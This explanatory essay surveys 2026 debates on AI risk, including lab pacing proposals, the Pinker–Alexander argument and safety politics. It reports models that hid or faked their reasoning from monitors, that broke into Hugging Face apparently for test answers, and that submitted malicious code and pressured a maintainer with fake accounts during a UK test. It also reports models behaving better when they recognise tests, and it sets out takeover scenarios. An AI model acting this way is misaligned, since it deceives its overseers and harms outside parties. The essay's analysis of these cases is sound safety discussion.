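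Some of the warnings are also good news for investors. The claim that "AI is starting to build better AI" alarms people who expect to lose control of it, but it also makes shares in the company that owns it more attractive. Salvaggio calls the intelligence explosion one of the promises of the AI boom and notes that Anthropic was aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion when it went public in November. The warning "We have no plan for controlling it" is much harder to explain as salesmanship.

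### The accord and the midterms

Soon after Trump dismissed the danger, the White House began to supervise it. On 29 September he and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name is misleading, because the administration now uses "super intelligence" for all AI, and the accord's commitments are voluntary.

The Super Intelligence Force, a task force, first met in October. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the task force commissioned a study of AI risk in cybersecurity, biosecurity and model control, and asked an official, Emil Michael, to set up a system for reporting incidents. A month earlier, Trump had called the fear of losing control of AI a hoax.

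On 3 December Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The minimum standards for companies' internal controls are not due until the end of January, a month after the auditors start. Karpf's question about who pays also applies to these auditors, since the companies will hire them.

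The industry's political groups also had a bad year. Leading the Future had started in 2025 with more than $100 million, and many people expected it to dominate the midterm elections. Hashim and Irwin found that it reported no new donations in the quarter before the vote. By Gage's count, political groups focused on AI had spent $72.3 million by 6 November, with $27.9 million coming from groups on the industry's side and $44.4 million from groups that favour safety rules or oppose the AI companies on populist grounds. Two of the populist groups, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, campaigned against 11 candidates between them, all of whom lost. Voters also went against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres.

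These results are weaker evidence about AI than they look. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, so some of the 11 may have lost for reasons unrelated to AI. Campaign groups also like to pick opponents who are already in trouble. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but the question combined two subjects. Walter, for example, would have said yes because of his electricity bills, and voted against the data centre. Transformer, which is sympathetic to the safety side, concluded that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local contests. The elections do show that the industry's money could not protect its allies, which may make politicians less afraid to regulate AI.

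### Fears inside the companies

On 24 November Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), based on more than two dozen sources who knew about the debates inside the two companies. Mills writes that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest models. The sources said these models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that some had hidden their reasoning or written out a false version of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could fix these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Employees with direct knowledge of the models also feared that executives would put profit first.

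Anonymous sources are hard to weigh because alarmed employees have more reason to talk to a journalist than contented ones, so "many employees" could be a small share of the staff. But the companies did not contradict them in their replies. OpenAI's spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that the hardest safety work was still ahead and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests.

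Some insiders would like to keep the strongest models inside the companies and sell only products based on them. This might keep dangerous abilities away from criminals, but only a few firms would then have the most powerful software in the world. It is another case in which a sincere safety measure could benefit the people proposing it. Anthropic's spokesperson pointed out that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

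By then Altman had endorsed his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development. On 30 November Amodei finally gave figures for his own proposed limits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that the size of the risk depends on the choices developers and governments make. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the five principles Amodei wants in law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole.

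Anthropic will try a voluntary version of the speed limit. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days (Parekh, 2026, *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*). Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

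To estimate roughly what the waits would achieve, Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that once self-improvement takes off, AI will reach a critical level after six more generations of Claude.

| Wait after each model | Total over six generations |
|---|---|
| 14 days (Anthropic's voluntary wait) | 84 days |
| 60 days (lower figure for the law) | 360 days |
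| 90 days (upper figure for the law) | 540 days |

In September Amodei had hoped to gain an extra year or two. The law he proposes would add about a year to a year and a half, but the voluntary wait would add less than three months. These totals overstate the delay, because Anthropic's researchers could use an older model to keep working on the next one during each wait.

One innocent explanation for the gap is that a company would fall behind if it waited 90 days and its rivals did not. Amodei has always given this as the reason for needing laws. But a company that sincerely feared AI and was unwilling to lose money over it would also promise very little on its own, so we can't tell from the 14 days which explanation is right.

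Many safety advocates thought that Amodei was asking for too little. In September Häggström had compared his plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 km/h to 50 when the only safe course was to stop. After the second essay he changed the 50 to 85. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, called the second essay a step in the right direction, but wanted companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiated with China. Investors seem to have been happier. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading on the news. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that shareholders expected the plan to cost them much.

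## Autumn 2026: Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander argue over the danger

While the companies discussed how far to slow down, Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander argued over whether the danger was real enough to justify slowing down. Pinker, a Harvard psychologist who writes popular books on language and human progress, has long been a prominent sceptic of AI danger. Alexander puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity between one in five and one in three. They agree about most other things, so political loyalty plays a smaller part in their disagreement than in many others about AI.

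### Pinker's case in 2018 and 2022

In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), a book about how life has improved, Pinker argued that people feared superintelligence because they wrongly assumed that an intelligent machine would want power and that enough intelligence could solve any problem. He also thought the stories contradicted themselves. They required engineers clever enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to put it in charge of the world without testing it, and a machine brilliant enough to rewire human brains but too stupid to understand a simple instruction.

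Pinker returned to the subject in 2022 in a debate on Scott Aaronson's blog. He thought "general intelligence" had no clear meaning when applied to machines. Aaronson asked him to imagine a mind like Einstein's running thousands of times faster, which would be formidable whatever anyone called it. *Steven Pinker and Scott Aaronson debate the nature of intelligence and superintelligence* (2022), a sympathetic post on the blog New Savanna, connects Pinker's view with his research on regular and irregular verbs. He spent years working out the mechanisms behind the past tense, so he would naturally want to know how a superintelligence is supposed to work.

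### The challenge

On 20 September 2026 Alexander, annoyed by some of Pinker's social media posts, challenged him to a public debate with money at stake. Pinker (2026) declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*. He wrote that debates with an audience vote reward clever put-downs and that their results depend on who buys tickets. This fairly describes the Munk Debate. He praised Alexander warmly but still called most of the doomers' scenarios preposterous, starting with the paperclip machine.

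Alexander replied on 6 October in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026). He agreed that debates are a poor way to find the truth, but said he had wanted one because he thought Pinker's public writing on AI was dishonourable. Pinker published a much longer second answer, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), on 23 November.

Four days later, in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, Robbins (2026) judged the argument in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand and scored it two and a half to one for Pinker. The piece is satire, but Robbins noticed that both men think AI is dangerous, want governments to regulate it and don't want an outright ban now. Alexander does think that if alignment research fails, the alternative is a permanent ban on minds smarter than ours.

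### Is intelligence a single quantity?

Pinker complains that safety advocates imagine intelligence as an amount that rises from animals through dull people, clever people and AI to omniscience. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

Alexander replied that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent still, and that at some point a model will surpass people. He accepts that progress will level off eventually, but sees no good reason to expect this to happen just below human ability. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to AI risk from MIRI, makes the same point with the board game Go. Within a year, AI went from never having won a match against the weakest professionals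 to never losing one against the best.

Alexander also challenged Pinker on psychology. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists call *g*, and researchers have found something similar in rats, primates and birds. AI models seem to show it too, since the ones that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts.

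This last comparison is weaker than it looks. A car built in 2020 is faster, safer and more economical than one built in 1950 because engineers worked on each of those things, not because a single quantity of "car quality" caused all three improvements. Similarly, every new generation of AI has had more data, computing power and kinds of training, so its skills could rise together even if they had little in common. But Alexander doesn't need *g*, because a machine that was better than people at science, planning and persuasion would be just as powerful if those were three separate skills. His reply therefore answers the first half of Pinker's argument.

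Comparing GPT-6 with GPT-3 does much less to answer the second half. A machine might design a thousand promising drugs in a morning and still have to wait two years to see which patients lived longer. Richard Hanania, a political commentator who published an email discussion with Pinker, has argued that intelligence has diminishing returns. In weather forecasting, for example, small errors in measuring today's air grow so quickly that even a perfect forecaster could not say whether it will rain on a given afternoon next spring. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues on related grounds that the idea of machines rapidly improving themselves far beyond human level depends on assumptions about growth that have too little support.

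The proofs of November 2026 don't settle this. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic soon used Claude to shorten the proof of the Riemann hypothesis from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. But mathematics needs no experiments, so Pinker can accept these results and still expect AI to be slower at medicine.

His point doesn't show that AI is safe, though, because a machine doesn't have to be omniscient to be dangerous. Hacking, for example, is closer to mathematics than to medicine, because an attacker usually finds out within seconds whether a break-in has worked and can try again.

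### How their forecasts have turned out

Alexander devoted part of his letter to Pinker's record, writing that Pinker had doubted since 2019, around the time of GPT-2, that AI would become much more intelligent. In 2022 the critic Gary Marcus pointed out that GPT-3 failed at sums such as adding one trophy to two. Alexander expected larger models to get them right, and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. GPT-4 could do the sum. In February 2023 Pinker observed that chatbots could not work out that somebody alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that the technology would "improve exponentially".

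On at least one measure it has done that. Bengio and colleagues reported that the length of task an AI agent can complete alone has doubled about every seven months since 2019, which is exponential growth. Alexander chose these examples to make Pinker look bad, but they are still a poor record. Pinker could be wrong about the trophies and still be right about extinction. The errors matter because he based his doubts about larger models on the same theory of intelligence that he uses to dismiss superintelligence, and people who made cruder extrapolations predicted better.

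Pinker in turn made fun of the dates in "AI 2027", the scenario Alexander helped to write. He described 2027 as the year its authors had thought most likely for doomsday, and noted that it was about six weeks away. He had the doomsday year wrong, because in the passage that opens his essay, the AI releases its biological weapons in mid-2030. Superintelligence arrives around the end of 2027 in the scenario, and people die about two and a half years later. The authors have since moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, so the same interval would put the deaths in the early 2030s.

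Not enough time has therefore passed to refute the scenario. Pinker would have had a stronger case if he had said that AI has progressed more slowly than the scenario's authors predicted, which they admit, and that forecasters who keep moving a date make themselves hard to prove wrong.

### Would a clever machine want power?

Pinker has argued since 2018 that intelligence and the desire to dominate are different things, and that people often have both because humans evolved by competing with one another. Engineers design an AI, so he thinks it need not inherit our ambitions. He offered women as an example of highly intelligent beings who mostly haven't tried to conquer the world. Alexander took the remark to mean that people fear AI only because they are male, and it was one of the insults that prompted his challenge. Pinker was still arguing the point in November on Michael Shermer's podcast,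 in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up* (Shermer, 2026).

Pinker starts from one of his opponents' main premises, the separation of intelligence from goals, which Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis. Pinker is reassured that a clever machine need not aim to rule, while Bostrom worried that it need not aim to be kind either. Their disagreement is over whether a machine would seek power as a means to some other goal, as the argument from instrumental convergence predicts.

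Alexander's answer, as Robbins summarises it, is that a machine can acquire goals its builders never intended, by drawing the wrong lesson from its training or finding a shortcut to its reward. Researchers have seen the first in the agent that went to the coin's old position, and the second in the models that broke into Hugging Face, apparently for test answers. The Hugging Face case supports Alexander's argument particularly well, because the models attacked another company to get something useful to them, though nobody had given them a lust for conquest.

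The reply refutes the claim that an AI would need a human-like urge to dominate to do harm. It leaves open whether AI systems will pursue any goal for long enough to need lasting power. A model that breaks into a computer to pass a test may stop pursuing that goal when the test is over. Safety advocates expect this to change as companies build agents that work for months on their own, while Pinker expects companies to notice and correct bad behaviour as they develop these agents. Neither side has much evidence about how future systems will behave.

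### Would it misunderstand its instructions?

Pinker rejects the scenario in which a machine told to make paperclips turns the population into paperclips, because he thinks such a machine would not be intelligent. He argues that intelligence includes balancing a goal against the other things people want and working out what a speaker means, and that an engineer would hardly forget to add these abilities.

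He deserves some credit for this, because language models understand requests well. If someone asks a chatbot to help "get rid of" a houseguest, it will suggest tactful ways to get the guest to leave.

But Pinker's argument also assumes that a machine that understands what people want will do it. Alexander had already rejected that assumption in 2015. A con man, for example, understands what his victims want but still cheats them. The question is therefore whether training gives a model the right motives as well as the right understanding, and experiments can provide some evidence on this.

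### The UK test

The best recent evidence comes from an accident in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and the model's cybersecurity safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the test. It then created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. The institute says no harm resulted. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*.

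The institute replayed the scenario to find out why this had happened, and published the results in October as *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. Yet when the researchers separately asked the model about such an attack, it often said the attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less often, and they more often said that they were being tested.

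Pinker could fairly point out that the testers had removed some of the protection that ordinary users' models have, so the test is poor evidence of how those models behave. The model showed no sign of wanting to rule anybody. It pursued its assigned task by unacceptable means, people found out, and later models did better, much as aircraft improve after a near miss. Others have read similar incidents this way. Korman (2026), in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, argues from an OpenAI agent's breach of a Medicare portal that the real danger is mundane and that the companies' fixation on a "machine god" makes it worse. Jerry Kaplan, a veteran of the AI industry, discusses what the incidents did and didn't show in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026).

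Alexander could reply that the missing safeguards are meant to stop people from using the model for hacking, and that a model with good motives would refrain from deceiving a stranger without them. The replays also count directly against the premise that understanding brings good behaviour, because the model could often recognise the harm when asked about it, and it attacked just as often when it knew the victim was real.

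The improvement in newer models is harder to interpret because a model, unlike a car in a crash test, can recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. In an invented example, an old model attacks in 40 of 100 trials and a new one in only 10, a reduction of three quarters. If the new model recognised 60 of the trials as tests and behaved perfectly in all of them, its 10 attacks came from the other 40 trials, a rate of 25%. The improvement in situations it took to be real is then much smaller. Pinker's confidence in testing therefore needs more support than a falling rate of attacks.

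On balance, the test supports Alexander's position on motives. It provides little evidence about extinction, because a model that bullies a programmer with fake accounts is far less capable than one that could overpower a government.

### Six steps to extinction

Pinker's November essay adds an argument about probability, which 网易's *AI真的会毁灭人类吗？* (2026), an edited Chinese translation, gives in full. Pinker argues that six things would have to happen in turn for AI to kill everyone. For the overall probability to reach 30%, each would need a probability of about 82%, and he plainly thinks nobody could be that confident at every step.

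The arithmetic is correct, but each probability has to be conditional on the earlier steps having happened, as in Carlsmith's six steps, and this can make the later steps much more likely. To beat a beginner at chess, a grandmaster has to play a sound opening, win a piece, avoid every trap and finish the game. Giving each stage a 50% chance would make him a heavy underdog, even though the skill that gets him through the first stage also gets him through the others.

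The table applies this to Pinker's steps for two imaginary readers. The first gives every step an even chance. The second has doubts about the first two steps but thinks a machine that passed them would probably manage the others.

| Step | Even chances | Later steps likely |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody builds an AI able to invent the necessary weapons | 50% | 70% |
| It adopts killing everyone as a goal or a means | 50% | 60% |
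| It hides this from its engineers and escapes | 50% | 90% |
| It obtains the physical means to kill eight billion people | 50% | 90% |
| It overcomes governments, armies and defensive AI | 50% | 90% |
| It carries out the plan without a fatal slip | 50% | 90% |
| **All six** | **1.6%** | **28%** |

The second reader ends up within Alexander's range without being certain of anything, so Pinker's calculation doesn't show that 30% is unreasonable. It does show how much Alexander has to defend, because 90% is a bold estimate of an AI's chance of overcoming every army on Earth, and other AI systems might well be on our side.

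Pinker also notes that AI depends on people to make its chips and generate its electricity. According to Robbins, Pinker considers this protection against an apocalypse, while Alexander expects people to hand over control themselves. Pinker's argument is strong for the next few years, since a machine that killed the staff of every power station would soon lose its own electricity. The argument weakens as companies automate factories and power stations, and in "AI 2027" the machine waits until it has covered the prairies with its own factories and solar panels.

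The second step is too narrow, because in Bostrom's argument a machine could destroy us as a side effect of pursuing another goal. The chain also omits disasters that would not kill everyone. In one of the stories Pinker mocks, by Joshua Clymer, 3% of the population survives.

He is more persuasive about the stories themselves. His essay collects some very strange ones, such as microscopic machines that spread through the atmosphere, enter everybody's blood and attack at the same moment. Each extra detail makes a story less probable, though often more convincing. But even if each story is unlikely, a disaster by one route or another may not be, which is why people lock their doors even though a burglar probably won't come down the chimney.

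Pinker dismisses numerical estimates of extinction as "moods with decimal points", a phrase Robbins quotes. This is only a slight exaggeration, given how badly the researchers in Grace's surveys contradicted themselves. But it applies equally to low estimates, and calling a scenario preposterous amounts to giving it a very low probability without stating a number.

### Safety without doom

Pinker wants AI to be safe, but he objects to treating safety as a question of human survival, because he thinks predictions of doom cause panic and fatalism and draw attention away from cyberattacks, biological weapons and agents that get out of control. In 2018 he described AI as a technology like any other, which engineers develop in small steps, test before use and keep adjusting. He quoted Stuart Russell's remark that nobody in civil engineering talks about "building bridges that don't fall down",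 because they just call it building bridges. Russell fears extinction, and he wanted AI researchers to make control a normal part of their work. Pinker took the remark as a sign that they would do so anyway.

Even if Pinker is right, AI safety could still need a field of its own, because ordinary engineering has always had specialists in failure. In 1954 two Comet airliners, the first jets to carry paying passengers, broke up in the air and killed 56 people. Investigators put another Comet in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the cabin pressure until the metal cracked. This safety research needed no prediction of the end of the world to justify it, and its findings on metal fatigue changed how everyone built aircraft.

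The same is true of much current work in AI safety. Researchers have to find out why a model attacks a project even though it can describe attacking as harmful, and whether a model behaves well only when it recognises a test. Bridge builders can calculate the load on a beam before anyone drives over it, but AI developers have no comparable way to calculate what a model will do. Pinker's view is compatible with this research and gives companies a strong reason to hire more people to do it.

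It leaves less room for research on dangers that no system has yet shown. The Comet investigators had wreckage to examine, and people could learn from their report. If the first serious failure of a superintelligence might leave no one alive to investigate, somebody has to study the danger in advance, using theory and weaker models. Alexander most wants to protect this part of the field, and whether it deserves much money depends on how likely such a failure is, which he and Pinker can't agree about.

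The mathematician Timothy Gowers says he doesn't know how much to worry about AI, but he has decided to act anyway. *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026) explains why he joined the advisory panel of the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which Jacob Tsimerman was setting up. Tsimerman had announced that he was giving up mathematical research immediately after receiving a Fields Medal. Gowers had always worried more about climate change, but he reasons that if mathematicians could reduce the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives on average, since there are over eight billion people.

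That calculation would justify almost anything if people could make up the 0.1, and Alexander listed the same trap in 2015 as a flaw that a badly designed machine might have. The calculation works better for Gowers than it would for a government considering a ban, because little is lost by using a few mathematicians' time, and their theorems may be useful even if Pinker is right.

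## Do AI safety advocates mainly want delay?

Critics often say that AI safety is a respectable name for holding AI back. In 2023 an essay in City Journal, the magazine of a free-market think tank, warned that the safety debate might slow America enough for a rival to overtake it. *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers*, an essay later discussed on LessWrong, more bluntly describes a network of lobbying groups that want onerous rules to slow AI research, or to halt it under the softer name of a pause.

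The charge can mean that most of what advocates ask for is delay, that their research is a pretext for delay, or that they cause delay whatever they intend. One of these can be true without the others. For example, advocates who ask only for better testing may hold up a product by a year, while a demand for a worldwide ban may have no effect.

### What advocates have asked for

The table lists eight of the best-known demands since 2023. They include those in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestselling book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, and in a statement on superintelligence that the Future of Life Institute published a month later.

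| Demand | Date | What it asks for | Does it require slowing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter | March 2023 | No training beyond GPT-4 for at least six months | Yes |
| Extinction statement | May 2023 | Priority for reducing the risk | No |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 2024 | Safety plans, a means of shutdown, liability | No, but it could hold up a release |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | 2025 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports | No |
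| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | September 2025 | A global ban on more advanced AI | Yes |
| Superintelligence statement | October 2025 | A ban on superintelligence until two conditions hold | Yes, for superintelligence |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | July 2026 | Tools for an international slowdown | No |
| Amodei's plan | September and November 2026 | Evaluators inside companies, a legal speed limit | Partly |

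Half of these demands require slowing, but the share would be smaller if the list included research agendas and larger if it included protesters' petitions. The change over time is more informative. Until the autumn of 2025, the pause letter was the only very prominent demand for companies to stop anything. A year later, the head of a leading AI company wanted a legal limit on the pace of AI development.

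The answer also depends on what counts as slowing. Katja Grace, who runs the surveys of AI researchers, defines it broadly in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), including any rule that halts a kind of work until developers can be confident that it is safe. By that definition, SB 1047 counts as slowing just as the pause letter does, since a developer without an adequate safety plan would have had to wait. The rule that a new airliner must pass its tests before it carries passengers also counts. Critics who treat every safety requirement as delay use much the same definition, which makes their charge true but not very damaging.

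Most people working on AI safety are not campaigning for a halt. Stephen McAleese estimated in 2025 that about 600 people worked full-time on technical safety research and about 500 on everything else, including policy, advocacy, training and pause campaigns. The resignations and essays of autumn 2026 may since have drawn more people into campaigning.

Money is harder to divide between aligning AI and slowing it down. *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?* (Herd and cousin_it, 2026) describes the resources going to each side as substantial. The $44.4 million that safety and populist groups spent on the midterms shows how quickly the political side has grown, but helping to elect a candidate who wants audits does not amount to funding a pause. The evidence therefore supports a weaker version of the charge, that delay has become a major demand of the movement's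 leaders while most of its staff work on other things.

### Is the research a pretext?

In an essay published three weeks after ChatGPT came out, Grace complained that people worried about extinction had "dismissed and ignored" the idea of actively slowing AI, although many tried not to speed it up. If safety research had been a cover for delay, its supporters would presumably have discussed delay among themselves, and by her account they hardly did.

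She retells the conversation as a short comedy. Some people decide that AI might kill everyone, so they set out to design a godlike, perfectly good machine. They give up after a decade and a half. When somebody suggests stopping the dangerous machine instead, they reply that it would be delusional to think they could coordinate so many people.

Grace collected their reasons against seeking a slowdown. Scott Alexander had listed three: it would mainly hold back the most careful companies and countries, the whole world would never agree to it, and asking for it would antagonise AI developers, many of whom were friends of the safety community. Others thought that regulators would get it wrong, or that safety research worked best on systems close to the dangerous ones. Grace also suspected less respectable motives: people hoped to live long enough to enjoy what AI would bring, disliked sounding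 like Luddites, and found building a mind fascinating.

She answered that people restrain valuable technologies all the time. They have held back human cloning, nuclear power and geoengineering, often without a world government or even a treaty. She was not sure that slowing AI was right, but she found it odd for people to consider it hopelessly ambitious while they were trying to build a perfectly good superintelligence.

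Grace warned that she was describing only her corner of the community, and since she wanted people to take up a neglected idea, she had some reason to exaggerate the neglect. But Alexander (2026), who argues the other side in *Against SURA*, gives the same history. He says that until about 2023, the conventional wisdom was that a global pause had little chance and the field should prepare for a race. The research itself is also hard to explain as a pretext, because training on human preferences made chatbots profitable, which someone who secretly wanted to delay AI would not have welcomed.

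After ChatGPT showed ordinary people what AI could do, advocates of a pause no longer had to persuade them that the subject existed, and Alexander thinks advocates were right to put more effort into getting a pause. In early 2024, MIRI announced that it would put policy and public persuasion ahead of alignment research because it no longer expected the research to succeed in time. It now calls openly for a halt, but it had worked on alignment for two decades before doing so, which makes it unlikely that the research was a pretext for delay.

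The economics blogger Nicholas Decker argues in *Three Points About AI Safety* (2026) that a "pause" is a pretext for a permanent stop. He says nobody will ever know for certain that alignment is solved, because people would have to use AI to inspect AI, and the inspectors might be scheming as well. He concludes that a pause lasting until we know would never end. The piece carries an advertisement for Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate the whole economy, but Decker says his views are independent of his sponsor.

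That follows only if "know" means "prove", and Decker's own closing example, borrowed from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, suggests it needn't. A visitor to an island sees a rabbit run past, and the islanders point and say "gavagai". The visitor can never prove that the word means "rabbit" and isn't, say, a curse, yet people learn languages anyway. Decker concludes that we have to be content with communication being "solved enough". By the same standard, a pause could end when alignment was solved enough.

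His argument still suggests a good way to test advocates' sincerity, which is to ask what would make them agree to resume. An advocate who can name an experiment or a standard of evidence wants a pause, while one who rejects every possible standard wants a stop and should say so. Decker also points out that some opponents of AI dislike change, or successful people, and would never be satisfied. Companies facing a movement full of such people may treat every warning as a trick, much as an army with the upper hand distrusts an enemy's request for a ceasefire.

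### Do safety rules cause delay anyway?

How much a safety rule slows AI progress depends a lot on when it applies. Suppose a company trains six models in a row and a safety check takes 30 days. If the law requires the check before release, the company can train its next model during the check, so each model reaches customers 30 days late but the delays don't add up. If the law instead requires a licence before training starts, and each licence also takes 30 days, the delays can add up, and the sixth model arrives up to 180 days late.

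A rule can also slow one part of the industry and speed up another. Amodei wants companies to wait before they use a new model to help build its successor. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues that the model should also be available to the public for at least 90 days first, so that people can discover its faults. That would slow self-improvement while giving companies a strong reason to release their best models sooner.

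Safety rules have caused long delays in other fields. One of Grace's examples is strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against it from the 1970s until the 2000s. The critics reasonably fear that a cautious rule could stay in force decades after it has served its purpose.

Some advocates don't share that fear. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) argues that the stakes of too much regulation are minuscule beside those of too little. She also argues that a badly designed rule will often just slow AI by accident, and she counts this among the harms of overregulation. She may be right about the stakes, but someone who barely minds accidental slowing has little reason to fix a clumsy rule, so companies have some grounds for reading bills from such advocates carefully.

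So far the rules have delayed very little. SB 53 and the RAISE Act mainly require disclosure. Officials outside the safety movement brought about the withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026, which lasted less than a month. In *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*, rahulxyz (2026) complains that the companies did almost nothing resembling pacing after their leaders signed the extinction statement, and sped up instead.

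The AI safety movement may even have sped up AI development, though its critics complain of delay. *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers* blames the movement for inspiring OpenAI's founders by persuading them that superintelligence was possible and immensely powerful. The essay predicts that governments will draw the same lesson and build AI for their armed forces.

### The demand to stop

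Yudkowsky and Soares share the common worry that developers can't reliably choose an AI's aims, and they draw the bleakest conclusion from it. Bensinger and colleagues state MIRI's position that the expected outcome of building superintelligence with anything like current methods is human extinction.

The book proposes a treaty under which countries would ban more advanced AI and research into better algorithms, and would monitor the chips that make both possible. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest a threshold as low as eight of the best chips of 2024, above which owners would have to accept international inspection. These measures would shut down the whole frontier industry. A year later, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) noted that Whoopi Goldberg, Steve Bannon and Yoshua Bengio had praised the book, and that a congressman had held it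 up in the chamber.

Even the treaty's proposers don't seem to want a permanent stop. Nick Bostrom observes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that the treaty has no end date, but that its proposers apparently favour building superintelligence eventually, after genetic engineering has produced people clever enough to do it safely. That means a delay of at least a generation.

The Future of Life Institute asks for less in its October 2025 statement, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. More than 100,000 people have signed, including Hinton, Bengio, Bannon and Prince Harry. Companies could go on selling and improving ordinary AI under such a ban. But a company that trains ever stronger models may find out only afterwards that it has crossed the line into superintelligence.

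Critics of both proposals ask what the time would be for. *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers* says that advocates can't explain why going slower would lead to more care or wiser decisions. In the LessWrong discussion, readers answered that they wanted the time for technical research, which accumulates whether or not institutions get wiser. But one of them, asked to imagine having a hundred years to work on the problem, gave himself perhaps a 25% chance of success. Another thought the field's progress looked healthy for its size, and guessed that its total funding over 20 years was less than the annual budget of CERN, the European physics laboratory (about €1.2 billion). A few years' delay would help a good deal if he is right about progress, but if the first reader is right, a delay would help little unless it lasted for generations.

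### Should one company stop alone?

On 31 October 2026 Scott Alexander attacked the view that AI companies and their employees must stop work even without an international treaty. He called it SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". As he describes it, supporters think that a company that takes alignment seriously should stop regardless of what its rivals do, that its employees should resign even if they work on safety, and that a country should ban the technology even if other countries don't.

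Alexander prefers a worldwide pause lasting decades, which he calls Plan A. If nobody can arrange one, he wants Plan C, in which the careful companies stay ahead of the careless ones and then stop together just before superintelligence. If their joint lead is six months, they spend that time on alignment research with the help of very advanced models, then release their own superintelligence just before the others catch up. A careful company that stops today, or a safety team that resigns, gives up this option.

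Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, argues that if you are helping to build something that might kill everyone, the obvious thing is to stop, and you need a very good reason not to. He accepts that a fallback plan matters and calls this Alexander's best point. But he thinks moderate versions of SURA probably help the fallback too, because resignations alert people to the danger. Recent events support him, since Amodei published his call for pacing four days after Jacob Coxon resigned, although Amodei may have been planning the essay anyway.

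The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving thought Alexander had argued against a weak version of a unilateral pause. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) describes a company that stops training stronger models, announces this, and moves its staff to alignment and products. If its rivals don't follow, it starts training again. A company with a two-month lead could try this for two weeks and lose at most a quarter of its lead. The plan is weakest at the decision to resume, because executives would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether their rivals had stopped, and Irving concedes that companies seldom act on such evidence.

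Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum who has admired Alexander since his teens, objected to Plan C on Alexander's own principles. In the 2010s Alexander urged people to prefer methods that work better for those who are right, such as honest argument, over methods that work equally well for anyone, such as violence. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) argues that racing ahead because you are the good guys works equally well for anyone who believes they are the good guys. He compares Plan C with the open jingoism of a technology entrepreneur who wants America to dominate AI. He says that the tone is very different but that both men would have their own side build powerful AI as fast as possible.

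This is unfair to the part of Plan C that comes after the race, since a jingoist has no plan to stop on the brink. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander's reply, which repeats that his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments and his second is a pause among the careful companies. Yet Buterin is right that outsiders can't tell Plan C from the jingoist's plan until the very end, because for years both consist of building the strongest AI you can. Rivals who see only the racing therefore have good reason to race too.

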